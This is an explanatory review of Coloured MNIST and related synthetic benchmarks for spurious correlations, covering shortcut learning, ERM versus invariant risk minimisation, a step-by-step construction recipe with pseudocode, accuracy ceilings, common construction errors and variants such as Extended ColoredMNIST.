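# Coloured MNIST and related synthetic benchmarks for spurious correlation and distribution shift

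## What these benchmarks test, and the ideas behind them

Coloured MNIST is a small dataset of handwritten digit images, each tinted with a colour. Researchers use it to check whether a machine-learning model has learned the pattern they wanted or an easier one that merely accompanied it in the training data. The colour usually indicates the right answer during training and the wrong one during testing. Several other synthetic datasets work on the same principle.

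The usual illustration of the problem is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category, trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture and most of the camel photographs show sand. The classifier does well on these pictures but fails on an easy one of a cow on a beach, because it has learned to tell green landscapes from beige ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents this as a thought experiment, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar failure in a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal.

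A few photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also measured the effect with images from wildlife cameras fixed at 20 places in the American Southwest. Their classifier got 19% of animal images wrong at the places it was trained on and 41% at new places. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new places was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets of places, so it probably does not explain the gap.

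### Distributions, features and environments

A distribution assigns a probability to each possible pair of input and label. A model learns from examples drawn from the training distribution and is tested on examples drawn from the test distribution. The two are usually the same, because people shuffle one pool of data and hold part of it back for testing.

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data cannot expose a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, using a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could classify them by shape, by position or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller, and all of these rules pass a test on images from the same source. The simple network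 they trained had learned position, so it did no better than guessing once stars and moons appeared elsewhere in the image. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

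The vocabulary for such cases rests on splitting the input into two parts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) has a compact version. Write the input as x = (x_c, x_s) and the label as y. Then x_c is a core feature and x_s a spurious feature if

P_train(x_c | y) = P_test(x_c | y), but P_train(x_s | y) ≠ P_test(x_s | y).

Cows have the same range of shapes in the training and test sets, but the share standing on grass differs. A spurious correlation is real in the training data, but it can't be relied on to hold in other data. Papers also call core features causal, stable or invariant.

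An environment, or domain, is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions, such as a single country, hospital or camera. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, with pasture behind 80% of the cows in the first and 90% in the second. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that the link is unreliable. Pooling and shuffling the two batches hides this difference.

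Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from an environment unlike those used in training. The theoretical goal behind it is more demanding. If R_e(f) stands for the average loss of a model f in environment e, where loss is a number measuring how wrong a prediction is, the aim is to make

R_OOD(f) = max R_e(f), taken over all environments that could arise,

as small as possible. A benchmark samples this maximum at one point, usually a single test environment in which the spurious correlation has reversed. A good score there is evidence about that reversal, and much weaker evidence about other changes.

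### Why ordinary training uses the shortcut

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the n training examples, whatever environment they came from, and looks for the model f with the lowest average loss:

minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) over all models f under consideration.

This formula doesn't distinguish good reasons for a prediction from bad ones. If the background carries any information about the label beyond what the model already gets from the animal's shape, a model that uses both has a lower loss than one that uses shape alone, so ERM selects it. This is not a defect when training and test data share a distribution, which is the only case ERM was designed for. Arjovsky points out in his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), that no other method does better in the long run in that case unless it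 assumes something further about the data.

Coloured MNIST is designed so that shape alone gives the right label 75% of the time, while colour gives it 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the training environment. A model that minimises training error therefore has to use colour. In the cow example, shape always identifies the cow, so Arjovsky concedes that ERM with unlimited data would use shape and ignore the grass. Real networks trained on finite data often still use the grass, which needs a separate explanation.

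One candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph, always pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks, so that either half was enough to determine the label. Scrambling only the digits reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling only the photographs made almost no difference. The networks were relying almost entirely on the digits, which were the easier half. Colour seems to be especially easy to learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two kinds of image network on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and found that the networks' internal activity encoded colour much better than shape. Colour was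 also easier to read out of the networks before any training. In a separate task with non-visual data, networks sometimes learned an easy feature at the expense of a harder but more reliable one.

Simplicity also cannot fully explain why models rely on spurious features. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes tasks in which a simple linear rule on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature predicts it only imperfectly. ERM still relied on the spurious feature. The paper attributes this to two kinds of imbalance that a spurious correlation creates in the data, one geometric and one statistical, and shows that linear models trained on data with neither imbalance do not rely on the spurious feature.

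In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, and it is also easier to extract. An ordinary model is therefore certain to fail on it, which is convenient for a benchmark, but this failure does not show which of the two mechanisms is responsible when a model fails on real photographs.

### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

The joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), and a shift can change either factor. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, warn that this can still make predictions worse, because a rule fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training inputs were dense. A change in P(Y | X) is often called concept shift. *Adjusted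 Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of sorting newspaper articles into local and world news. The articles may be the same everywhere, but which ones count as local depends on where the newspaper is.

The cow on the beach is a case of covariate shift. People in every country would label that photograph "cow", but such photographs are rarer in some places than in others. Coloured MNIST is a more severe test than this motivating example, because the relation between the whole image and the label changes. The task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). With the original settings, Bayes' rule gives a red seven a 96% chance of carrying the label "high" in one training environment and a 25% chance in the test environment, so the best guess for the same image changes from "high" to "low". (The inputs shift too, since red sevens become rarer.) More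 data from the training environments would not help a model that uses everything in the image, whereas in the cow example it eventually might. A method that does worse than ERM on photographs may therefore still do better than ERM on Coloured MNIST.

### Causes, effects and what stays the same

Coloured MNIST draws on the study of causation for a way to tell in advance which relations will survive a change of environment. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that the distribution of a target variable given all its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes on the other variables in the system, provided that nobody interferes with the target itself. To intervene is to set a variable from outside, or to alter the process that produces it. Correlations without this causal basis may not stay the same under intervention.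 Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of the number of storks, which helps to predict the human birth rate, although importing storks would not raise it.

The smallest useful picture has three nodes, with arrows running from cause to effect:

X₁ → Y → X₂

Here Y is the label, X₁ its cause and X₂ its effect. In Arjovsky's numerical version, X₁ is a random variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Y equals X₁ plus random noise, and X₂ equals β times Y plus random noise. Both noise terms have variance 1. The multiplier β differs between environments.

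A regression of Y on its cause, X₁, gives X₁ the weight 1 in every environment, with a mean squared error of 1. A regression on both X₁ and the effect, X₂, gives X₁ the weight 1/(β² + 1) and X₂ the weight β/(β² + 1). When β is 10, these weights are about 0.01 and 0.10. Since X₂ is then roughly ten times Y, almost the whole prediction comes from X₂. The error falls to about 0.01, so ERM would choose the regression on both variables. If β then changes to −200, the fitted rule predicts about −20 times Y and its mean squared error exceeds 800, while the rule that uses only X₁ still has an error of 1.

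Comparing training environments can show that the weight on X₂ is unreliable. If a second training environment has a β of 20, the best weight on X₂ there is 0.05, half its value in the first, while the regression on X₁ alone gives the same weight in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, tries to use such differences by seeking a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

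Coloured MNIST has the same graph, with digit shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. The label depends on the digit, the colour depends on the label, and only the second dependence changes between environments.

The link between causation and invariance fails if the mechanism that produces the label changes. Invariance also identifies causes only when the environments differ. Peters and colleagues note that if all environments are identical, many sets of variables can look invariant, including ones that have nothing to do with causes. Nor is invariance enough to make a model useful, since a model that ignores its input is perfectly invariant. For images, there is also a dispute about whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Schölkopf and colleagues treat digit recognition as predicting a cause from its effect, because a person first intends to write a seven and then produces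 the image. One speaker in the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization* argues instead that the label is an effect of the image, because it is an annotator's response to it. This dispute doesn't affect Coloured MNIST, because its makers chose the causal direction themselves.

### Why researchers build the data themselves

With natural photographs, nobody can say exactly which features predict the label, or how well. Hermann and Lampinen give this as their reason for using synthetic images, where they could directly control how each feature relates to the label. They could not do this with a large set of labelled photographs like ImageNet. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) write in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the field has no general and rigorous definition of a "feature", so researchers use partly synthetic datasets, such as Coloured MNIST, where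 features are easier to define.

Because the right answer is known, scores can be compared with a fixed standard. A model that uses only shape cannot be expected to exceed 75% on the original dataset, and one that does much worse in the test is using something else. The builder can also set the strength of the correlation, which no one could do in the same way with photographs of cows. Nagarajan and colleagues attached a two-valued "background colour" to digit data, raised its agreement with the training labels step by step from 50% to 100%, and reversed it completely in the test. A linear classifier's accuracy fell progressively as the training correlation grew. Synthetic data also takes less work to make. For the wildlife images, biologists sorted species by hand and at least three paid workers drew boxes around the animals in each picture, whereas recolouring digits takes a few lines of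 code, and Arjovsky and colleagues could repeat every result ten times.

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, long a standard first exercise in machine learning. Its compilers shuffled digits from different writers, who had worked under different conditions, so that the training and test sets contain similar mixes of writers. Coloured MNIST reintroduces a difference between environments, this time a known one. The current standard version comes from the 2019 IRM paper, where a network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Researchers have since used the same datasets to study privacy, meaning how much a trained model reveals about its training examples.

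The dataset is still used regularly. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses it alongside Waterbirds, which pastes bird photographs onto land or water backgrounds. The dataset is also a rather special case. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes its spurious signal as low-dimensional and strongly shifting, conditions that favour methods which compare simple statistics or known groups. The paper suggests that these conditions weaken when the shift is subtle and spread over many features.

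Large pretrained models still rely on spurious correlations, as the small networks of 2019 did, but training on a deliberately skewed dataset is a less useful test for them. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that such a test shows what a model learns from that dataset, so it reveals little about a model that has already learned from much of the web. They instead started from questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, identified 124 misleading cues, such as an umbrella on a sunny day, and generated new images containing each cue. OpenAI's o3 answered 50% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 85% of ordinary questions; random guessing would score about 41%. The benchmark includes only cues that misled at least one of three models, which exaggerates the drop in accuracy for those three, but o3 was not one of them and its accuracy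 still fell by 35 points.

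## Building Coloured MNIST step by step

Building Coloured MNIST requires only the ordinary MNIST images and two weighted coin flips per image. One flip decides whether to make the label wrong, and the other decides whether to give the digit the wrong colour. The code is about a dozen lines long, but small mistakes can invalidate the benchmark while the images still look normal.

### The recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues make three environments, two for training and one for testing. In all three, they give digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 ("low") and digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1 ("high"). They then flip each label with probability 0.25 to get the final label. Both training and evaluation use the final label. To choose the colour, they start with the final label and flip it with probability p_e, the colour flip rate, which is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and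 0.9 in the test environment. A result of 1 means red and 0 means green.

The code released with the original paper uses 25,000 images per training environment, although some published descriptions give 30,000. It takes the 60,000 images of MNIST's official training set, shuffles the first 50,000 and assigns them alternately to the two training environments. The last 10,000 become the test environment, and MNIST's official test set of another 10,000 images is unused. To save computing time, the code also keeps only every second row and column of pixels, which shrinks each image from 28×28 to 14×14. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives the same figures of 25,000 images and 14×14 pixels. The version in DomainBed, a later software suite for comparing methods, uses different sizes.

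In pseudocode:

```
take the 60,000 official MNIST training images and their digits
shuffle the first 50,000, keeping each image with its digit

environment A = images 1, 3, 5, ... of the 50,000    p = 0.2
environment B = images 2, 4, 6, ... of the 50,000    p = 0.1
test          = the remaining 10,000                 p = 0.9

for each environment, for each (image, digit):
    label = 0 if digit <= 4, else 1
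    with probability 0.25:  label = 1 - label
    colour = label
    with probability p:     colour = 1 - colour
    image = every second row and column of image, divided by 255
    if colour == 1:  red = image,  green = zeros
    else:            red = zeros,  green = image
    store (red, green) as the input and label as the target
```

The background of an MNIST digit is black, which is stored as zero, so only the pen strokes take on colour. A network receives 2 × 14 × 14 = 392 numbers per image. Unlike the paper, the original code gives the label 1 to the low digits. This difference is harmless because the code also reverses the colour numbering, so low digits are mostly green in both.

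A seven, for example, has the preliminary label "high". If the label is flipped, as happens for a quarter of images, the final label is "low". The colour then starts as green, and in environment A it stays green with probability 0.8. The most likely result is a green seven labelled "low", whose colour matches its label even though the label is wrong for the digit.

The preliminary label and the outcome of both flips are worth saving with each image, because without them nobody can later check which labels are false or which images have an unusual colour. The model must not see these records.

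### The causal graph

The order of the steps fixes the direction of every arrow:

```
         label noise      flip rate p_e
              |                 |
              v                 v
shape ----> label ----------> colour
  |                             |
  +---------> image <-----------+
```

Colour is an effect of the label in the interventional sense used in the causal literature. Repainting a finished red digit green does not change its label, but changing the label before the colouring step usually changes the colour. In the causal graph, the environment affects the other variables only through the flip rate.

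As in the earlier regression example, the effect (colour) predicts the training labels better than the cause (shape) does. Colour contains information about which labels are false because it comes after the label noise, whereas shape comes before the noise and contains no such information. For example, 57% of the green sevens in environment A and 75% of those in environment B carry the false label "low".

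The model receives only the image and the label, without any indication that the image consists of a shape and a colour. Koyama and Yamaguchi point out that the image holds exactly the same information as the pair of shape and colour, so tinting removes no information. Since the shape is fully visible in every image, a network that doesn't use it fails because of what it learned.

### Counts and ceilings

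The shape is "right" when the digit's half (low or high) matches the final label, and the colour is "right" when it matches that label. The two coin flips are independent, so the expected counts come from multiplying probabilities. In environment A, for example, both are right in 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of images.

| Out of 1,000 images | A (p = 0.2) | B (p = 0.1) | Test (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 675 | 75 |
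| Only shape right | 150 | 75 | 675 |
| Only colour right | 200 | 225 | 25 |
| Neither right | 50 | 25 | 225 |
| Shape right in total | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Colour right in total | 800 | 900 | 100 |

A rule that uses only colour correctly classifies 85% of the pooled training images (1,700 of 2,000) but 10% of the test images. A rule that uses only shape correctly classifies 75% of both the training and test images.

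Combining shape and colour does not raise the training ceiling above the 85% that colour reaches alone. The two agree on 1,350 of the 2,000 pooled training images. On the other 650, colour is right 425 times and shape 225 times, so the best policy is always to follow colour. Arjovsky and colleagues recorded a training accuracy of 87.4% for ERM, which is above this ceiling and suggests that their network had also memorised some individual training images along with their false labels.

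The 75% ceiling applies only to rules based on shape. A rule that always predicts the opposite of the label that the colour indicated in training would score 90% in the test. Nothing in the training data favours such a rule, so a test score well above 75% is a sign that information about the test environment has leaked into training or the choice of settings.

If the label noise is η, the accuracy ceiling for shape alone is max(η, 1 − η), as Koyama and Yamaguchi note, and the ceiling for colour alone is 1 minus the average flip rate. All of these figures are for a model that tells low digits from high ones perfectly. A real network misclassifies some digits, so the greyscale oracle, trained without colour, ends up slightly below 75%.

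### The two-bit model

All the statistics above involve only three two-valued quantities, so most questions about the dataset do not need images at all. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, replace each picture with two bits. They write the label as Y, the half that the digit belongs to as X₁ and the colour as X₂, and each of the three takes the value +1 or −1. An environment is then a pair of numbers (α, β):

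Y = +1 or −1 with equal probability
X₁ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability α
X₂ = Y, with its sign flipped with probability β

In Coloured MNIST, α is 0.25 and β is the colour flip rate. The training environments (α, β) are (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1), and the test environment is (0.25, 0.9).

What does ERM learn from this? With the squared loss ½(f − Y)², the best prediction for any combination of X₁ and X₂ is the average of Y over all the training examples with that combination. When shape and colour agree, the pooled counts are 1,275 examples where both are right and 75 where both are wrong. The average label, counted in the direction that both point to, is

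(1,275 − 75) / 1,350 = 0.8889.

When they conflict, colour is right in 425 cases and wrong in 225. Counted in colour's direction, the average is

(425 − 225) / 650 = 0.3077.

The full ERM predictor is therefore:

| | Colour +1 (red) | Colour −1 (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape +1 (high) | 0.8889 | −0.3077 |
| Shape −1 (low) | 0.3077 | −0.8889 |

The sign of each entry gives the predicted label, and it always matches the sign of the colour. Shape affects only the size of each entry, making the prediction more confident when it agrees with colour and less confident when it conflicts. Most networks train on cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities. For them, the same counts give a target confidence in colour's label of 94% when shape and colour agree and 65% when they conflict.

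The same derivation works for any label noise α if b stands for the average of the colour flip rates in two training environments of equal size:

agreement: [(1 − α)(1 − b) − αb] / [(1 − α)(1 − b) + αb]
conflict, in colour's direction: [α(1 − b) − (1 − α)b] / [α(1 − b) + (1 − α)b]

With α = 0.25 and b = 0.15, these formulas again give 0.8889 and 0.3077. They depend only on the average flip rate because ERM pools the data.

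The predictor that uses shape alone outputs 0.5 for high digits and −0.5 for low ones, since the average of Y given X₁ = +1 is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Its squared loss is 0.375 in every environment. The ERM predictor has a lower loss on the pooled training data, about 0.218, but in the test environment its loss rises to 0.985 and 90% of its predicted labels are wrong. Always outputting 0 would give a loss of 0.5. Kamath and colleagues show that the shape predictor and the one that always outputs 0 are the only invariant predictors across all environments with α = 0.25 and β between 0 and 1. IRM picks the shape predictor because its loss is lower.

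In the two-bit model, Kamath and colleagues draw the label first and derive both bits from it, whereas the recipe derives the label from the digit. The two approaches give the same probabilities when low and high digits are equally common, which is nearly true of MNIST, but not when an environment has a different mix. Suppose 80% of the digits are high. Under the recipe, a high digit still has the label "high" 75% of the time, because the label noise does not depend on the mix. If instead 80% of the labels are high and the shape is derived from the label, a high shape goes with a high label 92% of the time and a low shape with a low label only 43% of the time, so shape is no longer an invariant feature.

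Keeping the mix constant also affects which methods can succeed. Some methods from domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model to a new domain, force the internal features for each label to have the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that these methods could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM does, because the digits and labels are distributed identically across its environments. They would fail if the distribution of digits changed. A good score on the original dataset therefore cannot distinguish the two approaches. To do that, a builder has to vary the digits too.

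### Why a quarter of the labels are wrong

Flipping 25% of the labels makes colour a stronger signal than shape. In the two-bit model, only images where shape and colour conflict determine which signal is stronger. Colour is right and shape wrong in a share α(1 − b) of all images, while shape is right and colour wrong in a share (1 − α)b. The first share is larger exactly when the label noise α is greater than the colour flip rate b. With flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.15, the label noise has to exceed 15%.

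Without label noise, the dataset would resemble the cow example, where ERM with enough data can rely on shape alone. Whether a real network did so would depend on its design, the amount of data and the length of training, so the dataset would measure simplicity bias. It would no longer guarantee that minimising the training error leads to the wrong answer, and researchers use the dataset to compare ERM with other methods because of that guarantee.

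When label noise is between 0 and 15%, ERM's predicted labels follow shape, so its test accuracy can reach the ceiling, but its confidence still depends on colour. Kamath and colleagues use 10% label noise to construct an example where the linear version of IRM that IRMv1 is based on does worse than ERM.

More label noise would make colour dominate even more clearly, but it would also narrow the gap between random guessing and a classifier that uses shape perfectly. At 40% noise, that classifier could reach only 60% accuracy, 10 percentage points above random guessing, compared with 25 points at 25% noise.

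### Why the two training environments differ

The two flip rates serve the same purpose as the two countries in the cow example, showing that the usefulness of colour varies. For each environment, the table shows the average label, counted as +1 when it matches the label the feature points to and −1 when it doesn't.

| Average label given | A (p = 0.2) | B (p = 0.1) | Test (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
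| Shape only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Colour only | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| Both, when they agree | 0.85 | 0.93 | −0.50 |
| Both, when they conflict (colour's direction) | 0.14 | 0.50 | −0.93 |

Only the shape row is the same in A and B. Every row that involves colour differs, so no predictor that uses colour can be optimal in both.

Suppose the builder sets both flip rates to 0.15. The pooled data would have the same proportions as before, and the expected ERM scores would be identical. But the colour row would be 0.70 in both training environments, and the ERM predictor would be optimal in each. It would therefore satisfy the invariance condition, and IRM would choose it because it has the lowest loss. Because of how the dataset was built, a comparison on it would show IRM doing no better than ERM.

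The rates need to differ by a reasonable amount, because a small difference is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Arjovsky and colleagues found that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They have no general guarantee of this, but suspect it holds when only the causal features give matching predictions in two different environments.

In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) avoid the need for labelled environments by pooling the data and inferring a division into environments from the biases of a reference classifier. They report that this can work better than using the environments supplied, even on Coloured MNIST. The method should in principle work whether the two environments' colour-flip rates are 0.2 and 0.1 or both 0.15, since the pooled data has the same proportions in either case.

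### Why the test reverses the correlation

A rule that uses only colour has a test accuracy of 1 minus the test flip rate. With a flip rate of 0.15, the average of the training environments, the colour rule would score 85% and the shape rule 75%, so relying on colour, which the benchmark is meant to expose, would improve a model's score. At a flip rate of 0.25, both rules would score 75%, and test accuracy could not distinguish them.

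Making colour random, with a flip rate of 0.5, would be enough to separate them. But the colour rule would then score 50%, the same as guessing, so a model that had learned colour would be hard to distinguish from one that had learned nothing. Reversing the correlation removes this ambiguity, because only a model that still applies the colour rule from training would score near 10%.

The exact value of 0.9 is a matter of choice. Koyama and Yamaguchi instead draw ten test flip rates at random between 0 and 1 and report the accuracy in the worst environment, which is closer to the theoretical goal of low error in every possible environment. The highest of ten such draws averages about 0.91, so a model that follows colour will usually score about the same as it would at a fixed rate of 0.9, but its score will vary with the draw.

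### Construction errors

Most mistakes show up before training if you check how often the digit's half and the colour each match the final label. The digit's half should match in 75% of images in every environment, while the colour should match in 80% of images in environment A, 90% in B and 10% in the test environment. With environments of the original size, sampling alone should rarely move any of these figures by more than one percentage point.

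- Colouring by the preliminary label. This is an easy slip, since both labels are at hand when the colour step runs. The colour then matches the final label in only 65% of images in A, 70% in B and 30% in the test. Shape is now the better predictor, and colour adds nothing to it, because both depend on the digit and the colour no longer contains any information about the label noise. ERM has no reason to fail, and a builder who doesn't check may conclude that ordinary training is robust.

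- Adding label noise only to the training data. Shape then matches 100% of the test labels, and the 75% ceiling no longer applies. A score of 80%, which would be suspicious on the original dataset, would be a mediocre one here.

- Reusing digits between training and test. A network that has memorised an image can recognise its shape in another colour. If the builder draws new label noise for the test, the memorised label agrees with the new one 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), which pulls the score towards that figure whatever rule the network has learned. If the false labels carry over as well, memorising can push the score above 75%.

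- Reusing digits in both training environments. The percentages do not reveal this error. The same seven may appear once in red with the label "high" and once in green with the label "low", and the model sees only half as many different shapes. It also blurs any later test of memorisation, because one handwritten digit corresponds to two training examples. Dealing the images out alternately, as the original code does, avoids the problem.

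- Shuffling images and digits separately. The original code shuffles them in two steps and resets the random number generator in between, so that both end up in the same order. Without the reset, the labels have nothing to do with the shapes, and even the greyscale oracle scores about 50%. The stored digits will still match the labels 75% of the time, so the only way to notice is to look at some images next to their digits or to train the oracle.

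- Confusing the flip rate with the rate of agreement. Some code specifies how often the colour matches the label, so that 0.9 means a strong positive correlation. Making this mistake in all three environments is harmless, since it only swaps the names of red and green. Making it in the test alone gives a flip rate of 0.1 there, and the colour rule scores 90%.

- Drawing the flips again every time an image loads. This happens when the recipe sits inside a data-loading routine. The ceilings for shape and colour stay the same, but each digit now changes its label and colour from one pass to the next, and the network cannot memorise the false labels. The original code draws them once per run and keeps them fixed, with a fresh draw for each of its repeated runs.

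- Using a standard greyscale conversion for the oracle. The usual formula gives green about twice the weight of red, so green digits come out brighter than red ones, and the supposedly colourless images still reveal the colour. The original code adds the red and green layers together, which restores the original grey image exactly.

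## Choosing a variant or another synthetic dataset

The original Coloured MNIST fixes each setting at one value, so a score on it measures how well a method handles one shortcut. Changing the settings one at a time shows which ones affect the method's performance.

| Setting | Original value | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the correlation (average colour flip rate) | 0.15 | Does a shortcut still do harm when it is weaker than the core feature? |
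| Gap between the environments' flip rates | 0.1 | How much must environments differ before a method can use the difference? |
| Label noise | 25% everywhere | Does ERM fail because the data reward the shortcut, or because the network prefers easy features? |
| Classes and colours | 2 | Does the method still work with more possible answers? |
| Difficulty of the core feature | Low | Will a network learn a hard core feature when an easy substitute is present? |
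| Training images that break the correlation | 10–20% | Does the method need counterexamples, and how many? |

A designer can also change why colour and label are correlated, as Kartik Ahuja and colleagues did in covariate-shift and confounded variants. To study memorisation, a designer can add a pattern to a few images.

### Extended ColoredMNIST

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied four of these settings in a family of datasets called Extended ColoredMNIST. Their pipeline has four steps:

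1. Split the 50,000 training images at random into m environments, and keep the other 10,000 as the test environment.
2. In environment e, make each label wrong with probability η_e.
3. Pair each class with its own colour.
4. Give each image the colour of its (possibly wrong) label with probability 1 − p_e, and a different colour otherwise.

Step 4 as printed has p_e where 1 − p_e belongs, although the paper's appendix treats p_e as the flip rate. The error only swaps red and green when there are two classes, but it is serious with ten, because colour would then match the label in only 10–20% of the training images.

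Choe and colleagues compared ERM with IRMv1, the practical form of IRM. IRMv1 adds a penalty to the ordinary loss when the classifier is not optimal in each environment. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The test flip rate is 0.9 in the two-class versions.

| Version | Training flip rates | Label noise | ERM | IRMv1 | Greyscale oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.2, 0.1 | 25% | 19.6 | 67.6 | 71.6 |
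| Weak colour | 0.45, 0.35 | 25% | 61.6 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| No label noise | 0.2, 0.1 | 0% | 92.7 | 91.0 | 97.9 |
| Wider gap | 0.3, 0.1 | 25% | 28.5 | 70.1 | – |
| Ten environments | 0.3 to 0.1 | 25% | – | 68.4 | – |
| Five classes | strong colour cue | 25% | 41.0 | 62.0 | 71.7 |
| Ten classes | strong colour cue | 25% | 39.2 | 58.6 | 71.9 |

In the weak-colour version, colour matches the label in 60% of training images, while shape matches it in 75%. An ideal ERM predictor would follow shape whenever the two conflict, so it would lose no accuracy at test time, but the network trained with ERM scored ten points below the oracle. A shortcut can therefore lower test accuracy even when it predicts the training labels less well than the intended feature. In this case, IRMv1 closed the gap completely.

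IRMv1 did not help when the labels were clean. It lost seven points to colour, even with twenty times as many training steps, while ERM lost about five. Choe and colleagues suggest that the environments differed too little to matter when the core feature was so strong. Removing label noise also makes methods harder to rank, because only five points separate ERM from the oracle, compared with 52 under the original settings.

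**The gap between environments.** Choe and colleagues isolated the effect of this gap by keeping the average flip rate at 0.2 and moving the two environments' rates apart. IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as the gap was above zero, and beat random guessing once the gap reached 0.05. Its accuracy kept rising as the gap widened and eventually came close to the oracle's 70.6%.

Adding environments did not help in the same way. With flip rates spread between 0.3 and 0.1, IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* offers a theoretical reason, for a linear model with Gaussian data. The number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(|E|γ²), where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how differently they shift the spurious features. The total needed is therefore proportional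 to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it, and dividing the data among more environments does not reduce it. The result assumes that the environments together vary every spurious direction, which is easy to arrange with one colour cue but much harder with many cues.

**Label noise that differs between environments.** Real core features are rarely perfectly stable. Choe and colleagues simulated this with different label noise in the two environments, averaging 25%, while keeping the colour flip rates at 0.2 and 0.1. IRMv1 scored 70.4% with a noise gap of 0.05, against 66.2% with no gap, but fell to about 50% at a gap of 0.1, where shape was exactly as unstable as colour. Its score kept falling towards ERM's at larger gaps. IRMv1 seems to rely on whichever feature varies less, so varying the gaps in both label noise and colour flip rate would help test how much instability a method tolerates.

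**Classes and colours.** The multi-class versions have one colour per class, each in its own layer of the input image. IRMv1's accuracy fell from 67.6% with two classes to 58.6% with ten, while the oracle's hardly changed, so the drop was not due to the digits being harder to classify. The ERM scores are harder to compare because Choe and colleagues trained ERM ten times as long in the five- and ten-class versions.

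Using ten classes also makes it harder to tell from test accuracy whether a model relies on colour. If the colour is wrong in 90% of test images, a model that follows colour scores 10%, the same as random guessing. With two classes, that 10% would be far below the 50% expected from guessing. In a ten-class version, it therefore helps to also count how often the model predicts the class paired with the colour it sees.

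The same pipeline works for text. Choe and colleagues took 67,350 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and used a final full stop or exclamation mark as the spurious cue instead of colour. With the original noise and flip rates, ERM scored 30.4% in the reversed test, IRMv1 scored 61.4%, and an oracle trained on unaltered punctuation scored 61.5%. The oracle's score is low because of both the label noise and the simple word-averaging model. The dataset also includes a held-out test set for each training environment, so users can distinguish reliance on the cue from memorisation.

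### A harder core feature and no counterexamples

Digits are easy to recognise, so Coloured MNIST gives little information about core features that are hard to learn. Datasets of joined images can test such features. Shah and colleagues, for example, stacked digits with photographs and found that networks ignored the photograph. Their dataset has 50,000 training pairs and 10,000 test pairs, with photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The usual metric is randomised accuracy, measured after replacing one half of each image with the same half of a randomly chosen image. A drop to chance means the model depends on that half, while no change means the model ignores it.

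The photographs were not too difficult to learn, since GoogLeNet, one of the four network types tested, reached 95.4% with them alone. Shah and colleagues also made a numerical counterpart, the slab data, where they could define difficulty exactly.

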